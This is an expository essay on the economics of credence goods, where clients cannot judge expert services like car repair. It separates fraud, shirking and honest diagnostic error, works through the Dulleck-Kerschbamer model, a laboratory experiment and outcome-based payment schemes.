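# Honest diagnostic error and deliberate fraud in expert services that clients cannot judge

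## Services the client cannot judge, and three causes of a wrong recommendation

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot fully judge, even after buying it, whether it was what they needed. Car repair and medicine are the standard examples. A driver can tell that his repaired car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or only a small adjustment. A patient who recovers from an operation does not know whether he would have recovered without it. Winand Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed in time.

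The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added it to an older classification that already had search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, and experience goods, such as wine, which reveal their quality in use. Nearly half a century later Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, named the two ingredients of the original idea. The client lacks the knowledge to say what he needs, and it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the work, since a mechanic who already has the transmission open may as well mend it. So the person who names the problem also earns money from the answer. (Some economists use the same word for organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics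 of Credence Goods*, point out. Buyers of those goods know what they want and cannot check that they got it, which is a different difficulty, and no diagnosis comes into it.)

### The standard model and its benchmark

Most later theory builds on a model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, who wanted to sort out a literature in which apparently similar models gave contradictory results. A client knows that he has a problem but not how bad it is. With probability h it is major, and otherwise it is minor. There are two remedies. The cheap one costs the expert c and solves only the minor problem; the dear one costs C and solves either. A solved problem is worth v to the client and an unsolved one is worth nothing. That leaves four cases:

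| | Client has the minor problem | Client has the major problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Client gets the cheap remedy** | Solved, right remedy | Not solved: undertreatment |
| **Client gets the dear remedy** | Solved, but overtreatment | Solved, right remedy |

Undertreatment is a remedy too small to solve the client's problem, and overtreatment is one larger and more expensive than the problem needs. The table does not show a third problem, overcharging, in which the expert provides the cheap remedy and bills for the expensive one.

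The client is satisfied in three of the four cases. He learns what he needed only after undertreatment, when his car still does not work. He cannot tell overtreatment from good service. He cannot detect overcharging either, unless he can find out which remedy the expert actually provided. Even undertreatment is harder to recognize in practice than in the model, because a repaired car may break down again for unrelated reasons and, as Emons notes, a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to hurt.

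Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, set up a laboratory market in which the cheap remedy costs 20 (c), the expensive one costs 60 (C), a solved problem is worth 150 (v), and four clients in ten have the major problem (h = 0.4). By Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formulas, an expert who gives everyone the expensive remedy wastes (1 − h)(C − c), or 24 per client on average, and one who gives everyone the cheap remedy wastes h(v − C + c), or 44.

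Dulleck and Kerschbamer's benchmark result is that, under certain conditions, ordinary prices are enough to stop experts from exploiting clients who cannot judge the service. The clients must all have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on a solution, and each must be committed to accepting treatment from the expert who diagnosed him. The market also needs at least one of two protections. One is verifiability, which means that the client can prove which remedy he got. The other is liability, which means that the expert has a duty to solve the problem and so cannot undertreat.

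When verifiability is the only safeguard, the expert cannot overcharge but could still sell the wrong remedy. Suppose a garage charges 60 for the cheap repair, for a profit of 40, and 120 for the expensive one, for a profit of 60. A client who understands the garage's costs, as the model assumes, can infer that every car will get the expensive repair, so he will pay only what such a garage is worth to him. If the garage charges 100 for the expensive repair instead, it earns 40 either way and gains nothing from a false diagnosis. These are called equal mark-up prices. A garage without rivals prefers them because honest service creates 24 more in value per client, which it can collect in its price. A garage with rivals has to adopt them or lose its clients to one that does.

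Liability alone also keeps the expert honest, but with a different price list. The expert must solve the problem, but the client cannot see which remedy she used, so the market settles on one flat price for both. She then gains nothing by exaggerating the fault, and she bears the cost of any unnecessary work herself. With both protections, she stays honest as long as the mark-up on the expensive remedy is no higher than on the cheap one. With neither, she always does the cheap job and charges for the expensive one, and clients who foresee this may stop coming.

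The conditions are admittedly strict, and no real market has identical clients. A less obvious assumption is that an expert who earns the same either way will choose the remedy the client needs. In the experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with 936 participants, liability improved the market a great deal and verifiability hardly at all. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of the field, reports a later explanation, that sellers are not uniformly selfish. Equal mark-ups leave the choice of remedy to the seller's goodwill, which a spiteful seller lacks. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers in the follow-up experiment behaved as the standard theory of self-interest predicts.

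That is a real objection to the benchmark. But it concerns the expert's motives, and it leaves something else in the model untouched.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

In the model, the expert always learns the truth by examining the client. The client pays a fee that covers the expert's time, so the expert saves nothing by skipping the diagnosis. Dulleck and colleagues simplified further in their experiment by setting the cost of diagnosis at zero. The seller always knew what the buyer needed, so a wrong remedy could only be deliberate, or at most a slip.

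Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in their first footnote that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose and that their effort may be unobservable. They set both matters aside as less specific to credence goods, not as less important. This was a reasonable simplification for a paper about fraud, but it became a habit. Balafoutas and colleagues remark that most work in the field still assumes that experts identify their clients' needs perfectly, and often at no cost, whereas a real diagnosis takes time and effort and may fail anyway. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *The Role of Diagnostic Ability in Markets for Expert Services*. They cite a European survey of antibiotic prescribers, mostly doctors, in which 26 per cent said that at least once in the previous week an uncertain diagnosis had led them to prescribe when they would have preferred not to.

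Assuming that experts always know the truth also affects how people interpret evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite two studies to support the claim that clients are right to fear fraud. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. The Swiss gap suggests that informed patients get different treatment. The repair figure is weaker evidence of fraud, because a mechanic who recommends an unnecessary repair may have honestly misdiagnosed the fault.

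### One gearbox, three causes

A client's car keeps slipping out of gear because of a leaking seal, which a mechanic could replace cheaply. The client pays for a new gearbox instead, and the car then changes gear smoothly.

In one version of the story, the mechanic opened the gearbox, saw the seal, and recommended a new unit because she earns more on it. This is fraud, which means knowingly recommending, providing or charging for something other than what the expert believes the client needs.

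In another version, the mechanic never opens the gearbox. A proper inspection takes two hours, and the client cannot tell whether she does one. In her experience, cars with this symptom often need a new gearbox, so she recommends one based on the symptom alone. This is shirking, which means putting too little effort into diagnosis because the effort is burdensome and the client cannot see it.

Or she did inspect it for the full two hours, mistakenly took metal particles in the fluid as a sign that the bearings were failing, and told the client so. This is honest error, a wrong diagnosis that the expert believes and reports truthfully.

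In all three stories the client hears the same recommendation, pays the same bill and gets back the same working car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. The old gearbox proves that the garage fitted a new one, and a friend who knows about cars might take it apart and find it sound apart from the seal. The client would then know that the recommendation was wrong, but not why. The three stories differ only in what the mechanic did during those two hours and what she believed at the end of them, and the old gearbox shows neither. If she had instead recommended a cheap repair that failed to cure a worn-out gearbox, he would have come back to complain, but the same three explanations would be possible.

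Honest error alone can cause a lot of wrong treatment. Suppose an expert's diagnostic precision, the probability that her diagnosis is correct, is 70 per cent, one of the levels that Balafoutas and colleagues set in their laboratory. With their mix of clients, 60 in every 100 have the minor problem and 40 the major one. An expert who reports each finding truthfully and acts on it will overtreat 18 of the 60 and undertreat 12 of the 40. She will recommend the expensive remedy 46 times and be wrong in 18 of them, about two in five. An investigator who sent her undercover clients with minor faults would record unnecessary work three times in ten and could mistake her honest errors for fraud.

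With the same figures, once diagnostic precision falls below about 65 per cent, following the diagnosis costs more on average than giving everyone the expensive remedy. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own model, in which treating everyone alike can be the best a low-ability expert can offer. A mechanic who tells clients about the limits of her ability and replaces every doubtful gearbox overtreats many of them without committing fraud.

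Shirking is harder to classify. It resembles fraud in that the mechanic chooses it for her own gain and at the client's expense. In the experiment, a fully precise diagnosis costs the expert 10 and saves 24 in unnecessary work, compared with giving every client the expensive remedy. An expert who skips the diagnosis therefore keeps 10 and wastes 24 of the client's money. But like the mechanic who made an honest mistake, the mechanic who skipped the inspection does not know that the gearbox is sound. She may sincerely think it is probably broken, and her recommendation is a guess that she has not bothered to check.

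Economists have also modelled experts who may shirk but have no motive to lie. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2003 model by Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky in which all services have the same cost and the same price, so an expert who knows the right answer has no reason to give a wrong one. She may still not look for it, because looking takes effort and nobody can see whether she did. The reviewers call the outcome in which no expert makes the effort a "full fraud" equilibrium, although none of these experts has misreported a finding. This loose use of "fraud" is common, and it hides the difference between lying and shirking, which is the one that matters most for remedies. Equal mark-ups remove the reason to lie about a diagnosis, but a mechanic who guesses is still paid as much as one who makes a diagnosis.

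The boundaries between these causes are not perfectly sharp. If the mechanic who never opened the gearbox also bills two hours for inspecting it, that charge is fraud. Skill also depends partly on past effort, so an expert who neglected her training for years may now make honest mistakes that she could have avoided by keeping her skills current. Courts sort the same conduct into their own categories of deceit and lack of reasonable care. We can separate most cases by asking whether the expert believed her recommendation and whether she made the effort the client was entitled to expect. The cheat did not believe it, the shirker believed it but did not make the effort, and the expert who made an honest error did both.

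Both questions assume an expert who has beliefs and can choose how hard to work. An AI system that advises on gearboxes or chest pains may also give a confident but wrong recommendation. The client can judge it no better than a mechanic's, and there may be no mark-up on the gearbox to explain the error.

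## Why prices that remove the motive to cheat do not pay for diagnosis

Equal mark-ups, prices that give the expert the same profit on either remedy, are the simplest protection in the standard model because nobody has to monitor the expert. They remove a mechanic's motive to recommend the wrong repair once she knows what is wrong with the car. But if finding the fault takes effort that nobody pays for, equal mark-ups leave her worse off for doing it. The laboratory market of Balafoutas and colleagues uses numbers simple enough to work out both effects by hand.

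### How equal mark-ups make an expert honest

In the earlier example the cheap remedy costs the garage 20 and sells for 60, the expensive one costs it 60, and the client can see which he gets. If the expensive remedy sells for 120, the mechanic makes 60 on it and only 40 on the cheap one, so she is tempted to recommend it to everybody. If it sells for 80, she makes only 20 on it, so if she pays no penalty for a repair that fails, she does the cheap job on every car, including those it cannot fix. She gains nothing from a false diagnosis only when the price is 100, because she then makes 40 either way.

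Adding 15 to both prices would earn the mechanic more but would not increase her temptation to cheat, because the prices would still differ by 40, exactly as much as the costs do. Much of the appeal is that the client can check this with only the price list and a fair idea of the garage's costs, without knowing anything about gearboxes. But if the price gap were 39, a purely selfish mechanic would do the cheap job every time, and if it were 41, she would always do the expensive one. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, the theoretical companion to the experiment, point out that the standard model reaches full efficiency only when the price gap exactly equals the cost gap.

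All of this starts from a mechanic who already knows the answer.

### What the expert earns by finding out

Suppose now that she initially knows only what the client knows, that four cars in ten have the major problem. She can make a diagnosis with precision σ, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty), at a cost of 40(σ − 0.5)² in time and effort. A 70 per cent diagnosis costs 1.6, an 80 per cent one 3.6 and certainty 10, so each equal gain in precision costs more than the last. The client does not reimburse this cost and cannot see whether she has made the effort. If she does the cheap job on a car with the major problem, the car stays broken and she pays the client a penalty of 50. A court or similar body confirms the failure, so the client cannot invent one.

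At the equal mark-up prices of 60 and 100, a mechanic who never diagnoses and does the expensive job on every car earns 40 per client, the price of 100 minus the job's cost of 60. She never pays the penalty, because the expensive remedy solves both problems.

A mechanic who diagnoses and acts on what she finds also earns 40 on whichever remedy she provides. But with probability 0.4 the car has the major problem, and with probability 1 − σ she misses it and owes 50. That costs her 20(1 − σ) on average, so she earns

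40 − 20(1 − σ) − 40(σ − 0.5)²

Both terms after the 40 are deductions, so no level of precision can bring her back up to 40. She does best where a little more precision saves as much in penalties as it costs in effort. The saving is 20 per unit of σ and the extra cost is 80(σ − 0.5), so the two are equal at σ = 0.75. There she loses 5 in expected penalties and 2.5 in effort and keeps 32.5, compared with 30 if she made certain of the diagnosis. A selfish mechanic therefore skips the diagnosis and fits every client with a new gearbox.

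The expert and her client would be better off jointly if she made the effort to diagnose. With full precision the problem is always solved, which is worth 150. The right remedies cost 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 on average and the diagnosis costs 10, so the joint surplus is 104. Doing the expensive job on every car gives a joint surplus of 150 − 60 = 90.

An accurate diagnosis lets six clients in ten pay 60 instead of 100, so the average bill falls from 100 to 76. Clients save 24 on average, while the mechanic pays 10 for the diagnosis and her mark-up stays at 40. Equal mark-ups pass the whole saving from a cheaper remedy on to the client, which removes the mechanic's motive to lie but also leaves her no share of the gain from diagnosis.

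She can behave this way without deceiving anyone, because she has no finding to misreport. In the terms set out earlier, she is shirking, and the price list does not reveal it.

If the price of the expensive remedy falls to 80, she still earns 40 on the cheap job but only 20 on the expensive one. Without diagnosis, she earns an average of 20 per car whether she does the expensive job on every car or the cheap job on every car, because the cheap job carries an average penalty of 0.4 × 50 = 20. If she pays for a diagnosis that is 80 per cent precise, she will find the minor problem in 56 of every 100 cars and the major one in 44, so her average mark-up is 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 20 = 31.2. Missed major problems cost her 0.4 × 0.2 × 50 = 4 per car, and the diagnosis costs 3.6. She keeps 23.6, which is more than she earns without diagnosis and the most she can earn at any level of precision.

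| What the expert does | Cost of diagnosis | Her profit at prices 60 and 100 | Her profit at prices 60 and 80 | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive remedy for all, no diagnosis | 0 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Follows a 60% diagnosis | 0.4 | 31.6 | 22 | 86.4 |
| Follows a 70% diagnosis | 1.6 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 92 |
| Follows an 80% diagnosis | 3.6 | 32.4 | 23.6 | 96.8 |
| Follows a 90% diagnosis | 6.4 | 31.6 | 23.2 | 100.8 |
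| Follows a 100% diagnosis | 10 | 30 | 22 | 104 |

At 60 and 80, a minor finding is worth 20 more to her than a major one. Both this difference and the penalty are necessary, because the difference gives her a reason to look for minor problems and the penalty gives her a reason not to report ones she hasn't found.

A garage could still choose such prices, even though 23.6 is well below 40 in the last two profit columns, because her incentives depend only on the gap between the prices. If she charges 80 and 100, the gap is still 20, and she earns 43.6 if she diagnoses and 40 if she does not. The client keeps 53.2 on average, compared with 50 when a garage that does not diagnose charges him 100. Both sides gain from prices that, on the benchmark's reasoning, seem to encourage undertreatment.

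### What the penalty does and what it cannot do

Without a penalty, prices of 60 and 80 lead the mechanic to skip diagnosis. She earns 40 by doing the cheap job on every car and about 30 at best by diagnosing, so four clients in ten leave with their fault unrepaired. The penalty of 50 cuts the profit from doing the cheap job on every car to 20. By the same formulas, the penalty has to exceed about 38 before diagnosing becomes her best choice at these prices. Above that level she diagnoses imperfectly, and she reaches full precision only when the penalty is 90.

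At prices of 60 and 100, no penalty gives the expert a reason to diagnose. Without a penalty, she earns 40 whatever she does, so she will not spend effort on information that cannot raise her profit. If there is a penalty, she can avoid it without losing profit by always doing the expensive job, and a larger penalty makes that more attractive.

Even a free diagnosis would not help if it were fallible. Suppose a mechanic's diagnosis is 70 per cent accurate and indicates the minor problem. Among 100 clients, 54 will get this result, and 12 of those will actually have the major problem. If she does the cheap job, she has a 22 per cent chance of owing 50, which reduces her expected profit from 40 to about 29. The expensive job still earns her 40. So a rule meant to protect clients from undertreatment leads her to overtreat them, and she can say with some truth that she is being cautious.

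For this reason Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that equal mark-ups are "not a robust institution". If prices strongly favour the cheap remedy, a larger penalty makes experts more likely to act on an imperfect diagnosis. If prices favour it only slightly, are neutral, or favour the expensive remedy, a larger penalty makes them less likely to. They credit Dulleck and Kerschbamer with an earlier form of the idea, in a 2009 model where experts are wholly selfish and the diagnosis, once made, is perfect. *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) extends it to experts who choose how precise to be and who may care about the client. Among the price lists it considers, only those with a lower mark-up on the expensive remedy, combined with a well-chosen penalty, get every type of expert to invest in diagnosis.

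That result also covers the flat price that goes with liability in the benchmark, since a flat price is an extreme case of favouring the cheap remedy. Under a flat price, an expert who must solve the problem whatever it takes pays for her own diagnosis if she can reach certainty for 10, because she saves 24 in unnecessary work and keeps all of it. The discussion of payment schemes covers other contracts that repair the incentive and the difficulty of enforcing them.

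### When ignoring the diagnosis is right

An expert who disregards her own finding is not always doing wrong by the client. In the example, following a diagnosis of precision σ means providing the expensive remedy in a share 0.6 − 0.2σ of cases and the cheap one in the remaining 0.4 + 0.2σ. It also means leaving a problem worth 150 unsolved with probability 0.4(1 − σ). The average cost, counting both the remedies and the unsolved problems, is

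60(0.6 − 0.2σ) + 20(0.4 + 0.2σ) + 150 × 0.4(1 − σ) = 104 − 68σ

Giving everyone the expensive remedy costs 60. Following the diagnosis has the same expected cost when its precision σ is 44/68, or about 0.65. Below that precision, it is efficient to ignore the diagnosis and give everyone the expensive remedy. In the notation of the standard model, the threshold is h(v − C + c) / [(1 − 2h)(C − c) + hv]. It rises with the value of a solved problem and falls as the cost gap between the two remedies widens.

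A single client's case gives the same threshold. When a diagnosis that is right 70 per cent of the time indicates the minor problem, the cheap remedy saves 40 and carries a 22 per cent risk of losing 150, an expected loss of about 33, so it is slightly the better choice. If the same diagnosis is right only 60 per cent of the time, the risk rises to 31 per cent and the expected loss to 46, and a sensible client would ask for the expensive remedy.

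The figure of 68 also explains why full precision is efficient here. Ten more points of precision are worth 6.8 to the client and expert together, and even the last ten, from 90 to 100 per cent, cost only 3.6. But at equal mark-ups the expert gains 2 from those ten points, all from avoided penalties.

At 70 per cent precision, following the diagnosis beats ignoring it by 3.6 before the cost of diagnosis, but by only 2 once that cost is subtracted. An expert who ignores a 70 per cent finding therefore wastes very little, and one whose ability is fixed below 65 per cent wastes nothing.

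### What experts did in the laboratory

Balafoutas and colleagues tested this market with 576 students at the University of Innsbruck. Half played experts and half played clients, in fixed roles over 24 rounds, and the computer re-matched them at random after each round so that nobody could build a reputation. In each round the client chose whether to enter the market, and both sides received 15 if he stayed out. The expert chose a remedy without knowing whether the client had entered. The experimenters set the price of the cheap remedy at 60 and the price of the expensive one at 80, 100 or 120. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of the paper unless another version is named.

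One group of experts received a perfect diagnosis every time, another received a diagnosis with 70 per cent precision, and the computer deducted its cost from their earnings. A third group chose a precision between 50 and 100 per cent, in steps of ten, and paid for it. The client had full insurance in half of the rounds.

Experts followed their finding in 76.8 per cent of cases when the diagnosis was perfect and in 70.4 per cent when it was 70 per cent accurate. The gap is statistically reliable and appears with and without insurance, though it fades when the price of the expensive remedy is 120. These rates understate the gap, because an expert who does the expensive job on every car counts as following her finding whenever it is major, which gives her a rate of at least 40 per cent. If every expert either always followed her finding or always did the expensive job, about six in ten were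 followers when the diagnosis was perfect and about half when it was not. This correction is rough, since some students surely did neither.

Prices mattered more than precision. Balafoutas and colleagues report combined rates for the two fixed-precision groups of 84.1 per cent when the expensive remedy cost 80, 72.5 per cent at equal mark-ups and 64.4 per cent when it cost 120. The theory predicts this order. At equal mark-ups, experts earned the same from either remedy, yet many still did not act on their findings.

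The experts who bought their own diagnosis test this section's argument more directly. They most often bought 80 per cent precision, and bought full precision, the efficient level, in about one decision in seven. They bought no diagnosis in 16.1 per cent of decisions when the client was uninsured and in 20.7 per cent when he was insured. An expert who buys 80 per cent precision and follows the result produces a joint surplus of 96.8, roughly half of the available gain over doing the expensive job for everyone.

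### What the selfish model misses

A purely selfish expert is predicted to spend 3.6 on diagnosis at prices of 60 and 80, and nothing at the other two price lists. The first version of the study, *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2020), reports that experts spent an average of 3.80 at 60 and 80, 3.56 at equal mark-ups and 4.07 when prices favoured the expensive remedy. The first average is close to the prediction, but the other two are far above zero.

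The researchers expected some experts to care about their clients. Their model gives each expert a weight on the client's payoff, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for caring about his money as much as her own. Without insurance, an expert needs a weight of about 0.42 before she buys a diagnosis at equal mark-ups, and about 0.61 when the expensive remedy costs 120. The researchers therefore predicted that investment in diagnosis would fall as the price of the expensive remedy rose. Instead, investment was about half a unit higher when the price list favoured the expensive remedy than at equal mark-ups, a statistically reliable difference. The 2026 version of the paper no longer lists the prediction, although its regressions still contain the result.

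Experts spent slightly more on diagnosis at one price list, but more importantly, their spending hardly changed across price lists. They seem to have bought a moderately good diagnosis because they thought an expert ought to, with little regard to what it would earn them. One to seven days before the session, the students had taken a test of how they divide money with a stranger. Experts gave the stranger an average weight of 0.10 when he was better off than they were and 0.39 when he was worse off. Both averages are below 0.42, and the lower one usually applied in the market because clients usually came out ahead, earning €22.26 on average against the experts' €14.41. The model therefore predicts that most of these experts would buy no diagnosis at equal mark-ups.

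The two weights might explain the high spending at 120. When an expert does the expensive job for an uninsured client at that price, she makes 60 and he keeps 30. At 80, she makes 20 and he keeps 70. People who give more weight to a stranger when they are earning more than he is might take more trouble over his car at 120. This is a conjecture, and the difference it would explain is small.

Other results did show concern for the client. Experts who were measured as putting more weight on the client's money spent more on diagnosis. The difference was about 0.8 between someone who values it half as much as her own and someone who ignores it. However, this weight did not reliably predict whether experts whose diagnostic precision was fixed followed their findings. Experts also bought less diagnosis for insured clients, which is further evidence of concern because insurance changes only the client's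 payoff and gives a selfish expert no reason to react. In the theory, an expert who cares about the client should provide the expensive remedy without diagnosis if it is certain to cure him and he pays nothing for it. At neutral prices, or prices that favour the expensive remedy, even the most caring expert in the model buys no diagnosis for an insured client, but in the laboratory insurance lowered average precision only from 77.2 to 75.3 per cent.

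There are also reasons not to conclude that professional conscience makes experts diagnose carefully when equal mark-ups give them no financial reason to. Average spending on diagnosis was below four units, and it fell by about one unit between the first round and the last. Eighty laboratory units were worth one euro, so a perfect diagnosis in every round would have cost an expert only three euros in total, about a fifth of what the average expert took home. A mechanic who gives up two hours for each car over many years makes a larger sacrifice.

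Balafoutas and colleagues, however, attach a caveat to their results. Their model assumes that experts care only about average outcomes, but an expert in the laboratory who provided the expensive remedy against her own diagnosis may have been avoiding risk, both her own risk of the penalty and the client's risk of an unsolved problem. The researchers had described that policy as inefficient "or even fraudulent", and they concede that this reading may be too narrow, especially at 70 per cent precision, which is close to the threshold. I think the concession is right in substance, since at prices of 60 and 80 an uninsured client whose expert has a 70 per cent diagnosis keeps 70 on average if she ignores it and 68.8 if she follows it.

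They also raise the less charitable possibility that an imperfect diagnosis gives a self-interested expert an excuse, because she can tell herself that the finding was probably wrong. Separating the cautious experts from the self-serving ones would require a record of what each expert believed when she chose, which the experiment did not collect.

### How clients responded

Clients entered the market in 92.4 per cent of rounds. When the experimenters fixed the experts' precision, clients knew what it was. They entered 94.7 per cent of the time when precision was perfect and 90 per cent of the time when it was 70 per cent. So diagnostic error does harm beyond the wrong remedies, because some clients who would have gained from treatment stay away.

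Insurance had a larger effect. Insured clients entered 98 per cent of the time and uninsured ones 87 to 89 per cent, and this extra trade more than made up for the poorer diagnoses, so insurance raised the market's overall efficiency. The experiment's design largely explains this result. The client paid the premium of 80 whether he entered or not. He finished the round at −65 if he stayed out, at 70 if he entered and the expert solved his problem, and at −30 if he entered and she did not. An insured client therefore always did better by entering. The efficiency gain comes from people who would otherwise have gone untreated, and it would be smaller for a service that people cannot easily do without.

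Uninsured clients had less reason to stay away than they may have thought. Even if the expert charged 120 for the expensive remedy and used it on every car, the client kept 30, twice what he got for refusing. Some still refused, and clients as a whole were most reluctant at that price. Where experts chose their own precision, 86.8 per cent of clients entered when the expensive remedy cost 120, compared with 96.6 per cent at equal mark-ups and 98 per cent when it cost 80. These clients could not see how much diagnosis the expert had bought, so they had to judge by the price list. If they took a price of 120 as a sign of little effort, they were wrong, because experts bought slightly more diagnosis at that price than at any other. They had better grounds to doubt that experts would act on their findings, since experts with a fixed precision disregarded theirs most often at 120.

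## Payment schemes that reward diagnostic effort

The clients in the Innsbruck laboratory could not see how much diagnosis they were getting, and no contract can make this visible to them. But clients usually find out later whether the repair worked, for example whether the car still slips out of gear after a week. Economists have designed contracts that tie the expert's pay to that outcome, so that careful diagnosis becomes her most profitable choice.

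### Paying on the client's word

In the laboratory, nobody could dispute that a repair had failed. Elsewhere the only evidence may be the client's word, since a patient cannot prove that he is still in pain and could claim to be when he is not. Bester and Dahm (2018) study this case in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*. Only the client learns whether the cheap remedy worked, and the expert's pay can depend only on what the client reports. If he reports a failure, she must provide the expensive remedy in a second period. The contract sets three prices: one for the expensive remedy, one for a cheap remedy reported as a success, and one for a cheap remedy reported as a failure. The last price also covers the expensive remedy that follows. As in the benchmark, the client can see which remedy he got and must accept the one the expert chooses.

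With a second chance, an expert can skip diagnosis, try the cheap remedy on everyone and use the expensive one where it fails. On the laboratory's figures, this trial and error costs 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 on average, while a certain diagnosis and the right remedies cost 10 + 36 = 46, so nobody should diagnose if waiting does no harm. Bester and Dahm represent the loss from waiting with a discount factor δ, the share of its value that a benefit or cost keeps when it comes one period later. At δ = 0.5, a repair worth 150 today is worth 75 next period. Trial and error then yields a joint surplus of 88, the expensive remedy for everyone yields 90, and diagnosis yields 104. Diagnosis is therefore the first-best here, the choice a client would make if he had the expert's skills.

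If everyone could see whether the remedy worked, the first-best outcome would be easy to reach. The client would pay 100 for a problem solved on the first attempt and 25 if the cheap remedy failed, in which case the expert would still have to provide the expensive one. She would earn 54 by diagnosing, 40 by doing the expensive job on every car and 38 by trial and error, so she would diagnose.

This contract fails when only the client knows the outcome, because a driver whose car runs perfectly can report a failure and pay 25 instead of 100. To keep him truthful, the price after a reported failure must be at least as high as the price after a reported success. It cannot be much higher either, or a client with a broken car would pretend that it was fixed. So the low payment after failure that motivates the expert to diagnose also gives the client a reason to lie.

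In Bester and Dahm's best compromise, the client pays the same for the cheap remedy whatever they report. If the remedy fails, the expert's punishment is having to do the second repair at her own expense. The client has no reason to report a failure falsely, because a new gearbox adds nothing to a car that already works.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so that a later gearbox costs the expert 54 in present terms. The cheap remedy fails for 40% of clients, so she must set aside an average of 0.4 × 54 = 21.6 per client for second repairs. With a mark-up of 40, the cheap remedy sells for 20 + 21.6 + 40 = 81.6 and the expensive one for 100. She earns 61.6 when the cheap remedy works, 7.6 when it fails and 40 on the expensive one. Without a diagnosis, she averages 40 per client whether she gives everyone the cheap remedy or the expensive one. With a diagnosis that is always right, she averages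 about 53 before its cost of 10 and 43 after it, so she diagnoses. The mark-ups are still equal, but they apply to the expected cost of a whole course of treatment, and a diagnosis lowers that cost for the expert herself.

The most she will spend on a diagnosis under this contract is

h(1 − h)(2σ − 1)δC

where h is again the chance of the major problem, σ the precision of the diagnosis and C the cost of the expensive remedy. The limit is highest when the two problems are equally likely, and it falls to zero when the diagnosis is no better than a coin toss. It also falls with δ, because the threat of a second repair loses force if the repair lies far off. Meanwhile a failure hurts the client more, since he waits longer for something he values at 150, and the expert bears none of that loss. For a certain diagnosis and h = 0.4, the two limits move in opposite directions:

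| Discount factor δ | Diagnosis is worth having up to a cost of | The contract can induce it up to a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14.4 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 7.2 |

At δ = 0.5, the first-best cannot be achieved when diagnosis costs between 7.2 and 24. Below 7.2 the expert diagnoses, and above 24 she shouldn't. A diagnosis costing 10 is worth 14 more to the expert and client together than the next best policy, but no contract of this kind will produce it, and every client gets the expensive remedy. Bester and Dahm prove that the first-best can be achieved for every cost and every mix of clients only when δ is exactly 1. The losses occur when the cost is intermediate and the client's problem could easily be either one, which is when he would learn most from a diagnosis.

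This result comes partly from a simplification in the model, which applies one discount factor to both sides. A delay that halves the value of the repair to the driver therefore also halves the cost of the gearbox to the garage, although in reality waiting does not make the gearbox cheaper. If the expert counted the second repair at its full cost of 60, she would spend up to 14.4 on a diagnosis at any δ, so she would carry out the one costing 10. She would still not bear the client's loss from waiting, so the gap would narrow but not close.

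The contract resembles a Medicare proposal that Bester and Dahm cite. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, would pay hospitals a single price for an operation such as a coronary bypass and all related care for 90 days, including readmissions. Bester and Dahm recommend paying per case, "in stark contrast" to the standard model's advice to reimburse each treatment's actual cost plus a constant mark-up. When the first treatment cannot be undone or the client cannot wait (δ = 0), the expert spends nothing on diagnosis under either kind of payment.

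### One expert to find the fault, another to fix it

An older proposal is to have one person diagnose and another treat, as doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. A mechanic who only diagnoses has no reason to recommend a gearbox the car doesn't need. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, doubted that this was enough, writing that such arrangements would raise "new problems regarding the proper incentives for the diagnostician". A mechanic paid a flat fee for naming a remedy earns the same whether she spends two minutes or two hours examining the car.

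Bester and Dahm answer the doubt by paying the diagnostician according to the outcome too. With two experts, the amount the client pays no longer has to equal the amount the diagnostician receives, and this dissolves the conflict. These payments follow their formulas at δ = 0.5, where the single expert would not diagnose:

| What happens | Diagnostician gets | Mechanic gets | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
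| Expensive remedy | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Cheap remedy, client reports success | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Cheap remedy, client reports failure, expensive remedy follows | −55 | 165 | 110 |

The client pays 110 in every case and gains nothing by lying. The diagnostician earns 24 if she diagnoses with certainty, 10 if she prescribes the expensive remedy for everyone and 8 if she prescribes the cheap one for everyone. Her earnings are the joint surplus (104, 90 or 88) minus 80, so the choice that maximizes joint surplus also maximizes her earnings. The mechanic does what she prescribes. The same construction works at any δ and any cost of diagnosis, so separation always restores the first-best in this model.

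The scheme works only if the diagnostician can pay 55 after a failure. The mechanic profits from failures, since he clears 115 after one (counting the later gearbox at half its cost) and 40 otherwise. In the model he cannot cause a failure, because the cheap remedy always cures the minor problem, but a real mechanic could do the cheap job badly. He could also offer the client 20 to report a failure that never happened, and the client would lose nothing by agreeing. Bester and Dahm rule out side payments between the two experts, but their result also requires the client to refuse such payments.

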